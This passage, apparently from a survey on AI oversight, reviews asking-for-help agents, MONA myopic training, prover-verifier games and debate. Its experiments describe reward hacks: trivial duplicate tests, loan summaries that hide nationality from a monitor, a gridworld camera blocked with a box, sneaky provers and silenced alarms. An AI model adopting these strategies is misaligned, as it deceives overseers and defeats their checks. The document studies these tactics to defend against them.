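where L is now a constant that limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable. In words, advice for one situation is nearly as good in a very similar one. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption can still hold, but only if the measure of distance treats the two spots as very different.

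Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn about one region from advice about another. The agent has to guess in most regions, and the small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that a standard learning algorithm could learn.

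In their algorithm, the agent predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor gave that answer. If the case is similar enough, the agent acts on its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning keeps wrong predictions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do.

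If T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the regret is at most proportional to

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

which falls to zero as T grows. This may seem odd, since a longer life offers more chances to fail, but an agent with a longer life uses a stricter standard of similarity. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid it altogether.

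Safety alone does not make an agent useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the method to agents that must also earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that gets trapped early therefore falls further behind at every later step. They prove that both this shortfall and the number of questions grow no faster than about

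T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

which is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. The total number of questions may keep rising, but the share of decisions that need the mentor falls towards zero. For capability, this means that the mentor's time need not limit how much work the agent can do in the long run. The agent also performs nearly as well as the mentor on average, though the result does not show that it will do better.

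But the share of decisions that need the mentor can take a very long time to become small. The following table shows what that share would be if the number of questions were exactly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants.

| Dimensions (n) | After a million decisions | After a trillion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. One reason is that the agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. They expect that data collected in advance could improve the bounds considerably.

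### Keeping to clear examples

An agent can also be cautious about what its instructions mean. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts with the example of guessing the rule for a set of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and gigantic odd numbers. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four examples would be narrowest, but it is not a simple rule and excludes every new case. Yudkowsky wants an AI to learn simple rules that admit as little as possible.

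He applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito. Suppose it has seen five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisoned. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos. Showing the AI a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. With a narrow rule, the designers would not have to think of every poison, because they would only need good examples that happened to contain none. The rule must apply to the burritos themselves and not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

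Yudkowsky also proposes conservative plans, which use familiar means. For example, an AI asked to make a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building one with nanomachines. If an unusual step had important advantages, the AI could flag it for a person to check, but this helps only as much as that person can judge the step.

A commenter on Arbital doubted that such concepts need special work. The commenter argued that if the overseer has a procedure for eventually determining whether something is a burrito, an agent that can learn what is definitely a burrito will already make those to earn its reward. The commenter felt hopeless about the second case, in which there is no such procedure and the designers just hope the AI will extend the concept as they intended. Unknown effects belong to this second case, because nobody has a test for a poison nobody has thought of. A narrow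 rule may still exclude some of these effects by accident, but Yudkowsky warns that even a narrow category may contain a few dangerous members, which a powerful optimiser could find.

### What the mentor has to understand

Under these methods, what the agent may do on its own depends on its uncertainty, and none of them checks whether the overseer understands the action. An agent may therefore act without asking even when the overseer doesn't understand the effects. Suppose an AI had studied the pipes of hundreds of cities and was certain that chloramine would release lead in Washington. If its reward depended only on germs and chlorine by-products, all its models might predict a high reward for switching to chloramine. It would then have no reason to ask the engineers, and they would not hear about the lead. The agent may also ask about things the overseer already understands, because they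 are new to the agent.

An AI that knew nothing about lead dioxide might not have asked either, because Washington could have looked similar to cities that already used chloramine. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees require the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector is a major open problem.

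Even if the AI had asked, the engineers would have told it to make the switch. The formal guarantees would all have held, because the agent would have done no worse than its mentor, and the mentor would have caused the unprecedented event.

Asking a mentor what they would do can have an advantage over asking them to approve a plan. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor only needs to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. The agent also proposes nothing, so it has no plan to make look good. The mentor's ignorance may do little harm, too. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor might fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident because it is so complicated.

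Handing control to a mentor works best when the mentor can manage the situation. But the agent's earlier actions may have made it too unfamiliar for the mentor to handle. An engineer who has run a waterworks for twenty years may not know any safe action if an AI has spent the past year redesigning it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the results of other agents' actions.

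### When everything is slightly new

No two situations are exactly alike, so a cautious agent might ask constantly or do nothing. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, describe a household robot that asks for permission so often while making dinner, every 30 seconds, that its owner might as well cook. They propose that the robot ask only about actions that could do serious harm, as scored by a model trained on people's judgments. The model can be crude, because if it flags "add detergent to the laundry" as well as "add detergent to the salad", the owner only has to answer an unnecessary question. A more serious problem is that the model might miss an action such as putting a baby on the balcony, which could be deadly in freezing weather but has no dangerous word in its description.

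Without a mentor, an agent may have to stop altogether. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent earns nothing and learns nothing from it. The policy works well in familiar situations but may do unlimited damage far from them. If some situations are close to familiar ones, the agent can explore cautiously outwards from them. But Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee good results, and the agent's best choice is to abstain every time.

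The usual reply to the worry about paralysis is that the agent will ask less often as it gains experience. The Golden Handcuffs agent shows how this can happen even though every moment is new in some way. It treats a moment as very new only if a short program could pick that moment out, for example by stopping the first time a certain alarm sounds. Ebtekar and Cohen give each moment a novelty score based on such programs. The scores over the agent's whole life add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can score 1/1,000 or more. But an event that takes a long program to describe may score too low to make the agent call on the mentor. Covering events that need 40 bits instead of 20 would require an L about a million times larger.

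The agent also asks less often as it grows more certain, though its overseer may have learned nothing. After ten years at a waterworks, an AI might ask its engineers almost nothing, even if they understand its decisions less well than when it started.

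## Training on an overseer's forecast instead of on results

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a training method intended to ensure that "the agent only learns strategies that the overseer understands". The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is in effect a trainable version of Christiano's approval-directed agents and relies on the same foresight approval.

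In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Much research on oversight aims to widen the light so that people can evaluate more strategies. MONA is meant to give the agent no reason to leave the area already lit.

The method deals only with reward hacking that takes more than one step, such as an agent writing a weak test so that its careless code will pass later. Neither step would increase the agent's reward alone. The method doesn't address single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get a good rating. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks the more serious problem because early actions can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long series of actions can lead to situations no person has ever seen.

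### Where the agent's foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. In situation sᵢ, it favours the action a with the largest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for one step, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The part in square brackets makes the agent take those later rewards into account. If blocking a sensor at step 3 raises the reward at step 20, training makes the agent block the sensor more often, even if nobody knows why it helped.

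Myopic optimization drops the part in brackets, so that an action gets credit only for its immediate reward. An agent trained in this way would have little reason to prepare for anything. MONA therefore adds the overseer's forecast, and favours the action with the largest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A building robot could still learn to lay foundations before walls, but only because its overseer thinks foundations are useful.

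This is easy to add to existing training software. The developers let the agent attempt a task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on every step as if it were a complete task.

Many developers already reward agents for good intermediate steps, a practice called process supervision. MONA differs mainly in preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if later rewards do reinforce earlier steps, the agent learns to follow a process that looks good and also gets a high final reward, by undetected means if necessary.

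### Which later states the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem. They draw a diagram in which arrows run from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

In a ten-step task, an ordinary agent's action at step 3 affects every state and reward from that step onwards. Training counts all of those rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control them and the states that lead to them. For a MONA agent, training counts only the immediate reward and the approval for step 3, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the state at that step.

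A MONA agent could thus predict that blocking a sensor now would increase its reward at step 20 and still have no incentive to do it. This holds even if the overseer does not recognise the blocking as a trick, as long as the overseer has no reason to rate the action highly.

The theorem describes the incentives that training creates, but an agent can misbehave without an incentive. A series of actions that each look good to the overseer might add up to a hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but because it could happen, they can't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. They also give a small example in which looking further ahead makes an agent do worse. An agent that considers one step gets a total reward of 91, the best possible, while an agent that considers two gets −91.

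An agent trained myopically may still think far ahead, because it may need to work out distant consequences for itself to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such an agent might have acquired goals of its own, and might take a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training would not reward such an action, but an agent that does well in training might take it anyway. They credit the concern largely to the researcher Richard Ngo, who criticised myopic training in 2020.

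### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each setting, both agents received the same feedback, so any difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program, and another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. It then wrote the program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed, less a small penalty for long code. The researchers played the part of overseers who depend on an agent to help measure its work. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left it room to improve by telling it that it was a bad programmer.

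The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose ten thorough tests and ten copies of one easy test both get full marks for correctness. Without the penalty for length, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 if the agent's program passes seven of the thorough tests, and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 if it passes all ten copies. Ordinary training therefore favours the copies. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step includes only the test score, which is 0.1 in both cases, so training favours neither.

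The ordinary agent learned to write copies of a single test. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen. MONA agents also found the trick while exploring but did not adopt it.

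MONA removed the agent's incentive to write bad tests without adding one to write thorough tests. The agent wrote good tests because the model already tended to. A model that tended to write poor tests before training might have continued to do so.

### Deciding on loans

In another setting, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. In the data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. The researchers did not want the agent to use nationality. The agent first wrote a summary of the application, and a monitor deducted reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

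In five training runs of each kind, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored well above it. The monitor deducted almost nothing from either. To find out how the ordinary agents scored higher, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had learned to pass the forbidden information from the summary to the decision without the monitor detecting it.

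In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still passed nationality on without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that this reluctance shaped which strategies it tried. An agent may therefore hide its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them, so the absence of a warning from the monitor is weak evidence that the agent is following the approved process.

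To check whether the trick took two coordinated steps, the researchers also gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions were nearly as good as the agent's, so most of the trick's effect came from the summary alone. Later, the agent clearly outperformed the copy because it had learned to read its own summaries better.

### Blocking the camera

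The last setting was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole, and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, so the task ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. If the intended solution took 6 moves, the agent would earn 0.94, and if the trick took 20, it would earn 1.80.

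The researchers based approval on a calculation of how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. With this perfect forecast, the MONA agent pushed in one box. It blocked the camera more often as the researchers let it count rewards further into the future. When they added random errors to the forecast, the agent had to look several moves ahead to finish the task at all. Even with large errors, they could find a number of moves for it to look ahead that let it do well without blocking the camera.

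The number of steps an agent can safely look ahead depends on how complicated the hack is. When the researchers changed the world so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning to block it. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps its worst hack needs, so they would have to guess and leave a safety margin.

In the gridworld, the researchers could also start with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. Since this agent had used the hack from the start, its change in behaviour can't be explained by its not having discovered the hack yet.

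In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### Keeping results out of the approval

Using observed results to improve the overseer's forecasts can bring reward hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan setting. They had an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could not coordinate with its own later self, because the copy never changed. But it still brought back the hack by learning to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

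Approval based on results is outcome feedback, so it can reward hacks the overseer never thought of. Approval based on simulated results has much the same problem if the simulation is accurate enough to include the hack. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval, from the safest to one that is ordinary reinforcement learning.

| What the approval is based on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
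| The overseer's forecast of finishing the task itself | The agent can only do what helps the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer may be wrong or misled |
| The forecast of a stronger predictor | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
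| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | The agent can learn any hack |

They expect that training on the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be to the agent will be the right choice in many cases, since people can often recognise a good plan they could not have made.

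A prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen, is one example of a stronger predictor. The blog post named it as an acceptable source of approval because it forecasts results instead of waiting for them. Later in 2025 the researchers clarified that a market accurate enough to act as a simulator would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacking. In the loan example, traders might notice that a summary revealed the applicant's nationality, realise that the agent would use this information, and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward. A forecast protects the overseer only if the overseer shares the forecaster's understanding or trusts the forecaster's motives.

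In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers recommended a sensible exception to the ban on results. The overseer of an agent using a computer would see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors. The overseer can also see everything that happened before the action it is rating. If it wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, it can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table.

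### When a model does the forecasting

The gridworld agent received a perfect forecast, which no overseer has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with a learned forecast. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

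| | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The top two rows come from data that the original researchers released, and the last comes from Heath's experiment. The comparison is unequal because Heath's experiments were small pilots, mostly with a single run of each version. The best one trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no chance to hack, so the zero in the last row may reflect poor training rather than safety. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or brought the hacking back.

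Even if the result had been better, someone would still have to supply examples of hacking to train one of the classifiers. A program can do this in a gridworld where the hack is already known, but MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise the hack.

### Hacks that take one step

MONA does not discourage a bad action that earns a high rating by itself. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that only listed each test and its expected answer. This takes one step, so MONA did not discourage it, but the penalty for long code did, more or less by luck.

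Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch, provided the steps are small. A designer has to choose steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are too small for any one of them to do unacceptable damage. Even a single action, such as sending an email, may do a great deal of harm. A step might be one reply in a conversation, or a hundred clicks if the overseer can follow that many. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the safe size might be very small for a strongly superhuman agent, and that nobody knows how small.

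Ratings of single steps can also become a worse measure of the quality of the work. *AdaptEvo* (2026) reports training runs in which a language model graded how an agent worked, and a separate score compared the agent's decisions with reference answers. In one run, the average grade for the process rose from 0.936 to 0.981 while agreement with the reference answers fell from 0.569 to 0.455. The same thing happened with a different grading model and a simplified marking scheme. In another run with that second grading model, both scores rose. These runs did not test MONA, and the reference answers were also an imperfect measure, but the results suggest that much depends on what the overseer is told to look for.

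An overseer that never looked at results would not notice such a decline. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest keeping a good evaluation out of training. That would reveal the problem, but developers would presumably then revise the marking scheme until the results improved, and each revision would let a little information about results back into the approval. A few revisions by people who understand why the scheme failed are probably harmless, but thousands of automatic ones would come close to training on results.

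### What MONA means by understanding

The overseer in MONA approves an action because it expects the action to turn out well. As in Dai's proposal, the overseer may be unable to explain why, and it may have misunderstood the action entirely. MONA therefore achieves less than its stated aim. It removes an incentive to learn plans that the overseer cannot follow, but it does not verify that the overseer understands any particular action, and it checks nothing after training.

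A commenter on the blog post proposed giving the people who rate the steps an instruction that comes much closer to the rule. Raters should score an agent's leap that they cannot follow, even a correct one, below a longer series of steps that reaches the same conclusion and makes sense throughout. For long tasks, AI debaters would point out problems to them. The overseer would then be refusing what it does not understand, but it would still have to notice when it does not understand something.

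### The cost, according to its inventors and others

Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will get less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", because it doesn't try to maximise the total. An agent trained with it will not learn strategies that people cannot follow, whether harmful or excellent. It would probably never have found Move 37, which astonished expert Go players in 2016. The researchers consider this trade-off worthwhile for strongly superhuman systems but not for the systems of 2025. They advised developers of those systems to improve their monitoring first.

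They also prove a limit on this loss. If the approval for each action is an accurate forecast of how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, if a chess player judges positions reliably but often overlooks good moves, an agent trained on her judgments would find those moves. If the forecast is accurate for the best possible player, the agent plays perfectly. But in these results, success means a high score on the reward as written. If that reward is faulty, an overseer who forecast it perfectly would train the agent to exploit the flaw, so the overseer has to forecast how well each action will achieve what people want.

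In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Steven Byrnes argues that this kind of supervision would cause a much larger loss of capability, which he calls "a very big alignment tax", once AI systems are powerful enough for safety to matter most.

It is still unknown how much performance, if any, MONA loses on tasks where ordinary training works as intended. Judged by what the designers wanted, MONA improved performance in the programming task, and in the loan task it lost only the accuracy that came from using nationality. But the researchers had built both tasks so that ordinary training would go wrong. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable, they replied that they would like to see them too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start but could not get even ordinary multi-step training of language models to work well, and most of the team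 had since moved on.

The researchers' advice to wait also reflected conditions in early 2025, when one of them wrote that there was not much serious reward hacking. It has since become routine, as Rogero's survey found. Developers mostly respond by looking for hacks and patching them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two language models while auditors reviewed records of the agents' behaviour, closed the loopholes they found and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. That is a good result, but it leaves out any hacks that nobody confirmed, and Farquhar and colleagues expect patching to fail when agents find hacks that nobody can recognise. The hack that OpenAI overlooked for so long suggests that some overseers may already be near that point.

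### A forecast made in 2000

A forecaster in Washington in 2000 would almost certainly have approved the switch to chloramine, because there was no reason to expect lead in the tap water. A MONA agent that proposed the switch would have received a high reward, and the lead readings of the next two years would not have changed it. Outcome feedback would have worked better. If the reward had covered lead levels, an agent trained on the results of many such switches would have become less likely to propose them, even if nobody understood the chemistry.

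The comparison would change if the agent had also chosen which homes to sample. An ordinary agent rewarded for low lead readings could learn to pick homes without lead pipes, months before the readings came in. The water would be no safer, but the engineers might take the readings as good news. A MONA agent would not be rewarded for the lower readings, and would choose those homes only if the engineers thought in advance that this was a good way to sample.

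MONA therefore protects people from an agent that exploits their ignorance, but not from mistakes they make because of it. The engineers could still have improved their forecasts as events unfolded. By 2002 they had seen the readings and could have given a high rating to a proposal to add orthophosphate.

An AI that already knew about the lead dioxide in 2000 could have made that proposal at the start, but the engineers would have seen little point in it unless the AI explained the danger. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent argue for an action before the overseer rates it. They warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent then earns reward for being persuasive.

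## Requiring the AI to give an explanation that can be checked

An agent that knows of a danger, or of a good reason for an unusual step, could explain it to the overseer. In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, Dai suggested that the agent submit an explanation with every action, which the overseer would use as a hint when judging the action. An action would then count as understood if the overseer could follow the agent's reasons for it.

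The idea is appealing because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In the chess example, Arthur could show Hugh the moves that follow the queen sacrifice. Hugh might then see the win, and the restriction would not stop Arthur from playing the sacrifice. The agent could use any plan whose explanation the overseer can follow, including plans the overseer would never have thought of.

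Christiano replied that there were two problems. First, an overseer sometimes needs hints to see why an action is bad, and the agent proposing the action has no reason to offer them. Another AI could argue against the proposal, but then somebody has to show that such debates work. Second, an agent can learn things from complicated regularities in its training data, and hints aren't enough to pass this knowledge on. For example, an agent trained on millions of network attacks might recognise dangerous traffic without being able to write down a reason.

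Dai still thought explanations would be enough in the network example. Christiano answered that nobody had an argument that rewarding an agent for convincing its overseer would make it act well, even if the agent could explain itself.

### Paying for explanations

A designer could reward the agent for its explanation as well as its action. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines Christiano's scheme in which the agent's reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a score for how informative the explanation is. The two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. The agent will then tend either to choose actions it can explain well, whether or not they are good, or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation.

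Suppose an agent can propose either a network defence that works or a change that only stops the alarms, and the overseer rates actions from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Rating | Informativeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound defence, full explanation | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Silenced alarms, full explanation | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Silenced alarms, vague explanation | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The vague explanation scores highest. Doubling the weight on informativeness would make the sound defence the best choice, but if the weight were above 6, the agent would do best by silencing the alarms and explaining exactly what it had done.

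Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, using everything it has learned from earlier explanations, and reward only new information. Silencing the alarms with a full explanation would then earn a reward of 10 + 4 = 14 the first time and nothing afterwards. Training treats each action as a separate task, so the agent gains nothing by saving the trick for later.

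Saunders admits that this makes explaining much harder to learn, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. An agent may also be able to carry out a deceptive strategy some time before it can explain it. And the scheme fails if the explanation of one trick doesn't help the overseer recognise others like it.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a model to write explanations that a much weaker checker could rely on. A large language model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a small one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

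They wanted the pair to have two properties. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier provers.
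2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The next verifier also trains on the new solutions, so old tricks stop working and the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution found Shawna's age correctly but then claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader could catch the mistake only by going back to the question.

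To test whether the training helped people, Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They compared the game with ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers. Ordinary training made the prover much more accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions. The game also made the helpful prover substantially more accurate, and people could judge its solutions as well as those of the starting model.

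However, the game achieved only about half the improvement in accuracy that ordinary training did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for ordinary training. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, and this result is one of the few direct measurements of what is lost by making an AI's work checkable.

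Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, an approach similar to one Christiano had doubted would work. In early rounds, the prover ended up giving wrong answers more than 80% of the time. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool, but in a small pilot study people became no better at judging the solutions.

With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check a given prover's work. If so, a person might be unable to check a strongly superhuman agent's work directly, however clearly the agent wrote.

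The method also needs training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on them will explain itself just as clearly on other problems, but they did not test this. When an overseer judges a new plan for a city's water, the plan's side effects are not known in advance.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Part of the tax may arise because the prover uses the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model to convince the verifier. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver for correctness alone, then training a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers.

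On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee caution that this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They also ran no tests with people, so whether people can check the translations is still unknown.

The translator avoids the tax because it doesn't have to report how the solver reached the answer. This is harmless in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction, aiming to let a checker see whether a solution is correct regardless of how the prover arrived at it. But an overseer who wants to know why an agent chose an action needs more than a good argument for it.

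Without special training, more capable models may produce reasoning that is somewhat harder for weaker models to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models by giving the opening parts to two small models, which then tried to finish the problems. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help the small models less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first, so capable models can write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

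### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An overseer who needs reasons against a proposal could get them from a debate, in which one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The attacking AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defending AI traces the function step by step, and the attacking AI disputes a single step that relies on a code library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed. The person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

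Having a critic check the AI's explanation works only if the critic can find the flaws in it. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Each step then looks sound even though the conclusion is false, and neither debater can say where the argument goes wrong.

Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for numbers of this size. The critic picks a range, the debater divides it into smaller ranges, and the critic is no closer to finding the flaw. In debate experiments that Barnes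 described in 2020, this kind of argument also arose without anyone planning it.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the prover still breaks the question into subclaims, but the critic, now called the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover gains by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong in a particular direction.

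The estimator can defeat the prover's argument without locating the flaw. In the example of the huge number, suppose exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and concludes that the prover's overall claim is false. Whichever range the prover picks is probably free of factors, in which case the estimator's 90% was off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little.

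### What prover-estimator debate proves

The theorem depends on how much a conclusion relies on each subclaim. A breakdown of a question is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most an e chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · e chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

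If the breakdown has d levels, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. This requires a stable breakdown in which the prover can answer every subquestion. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

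where η is a small margin. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. This upper limit holds even for unstable arguments, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile. An honest prover whose only good argument is fragile will lose, though, because the method cannot tell it from a dishonest one.

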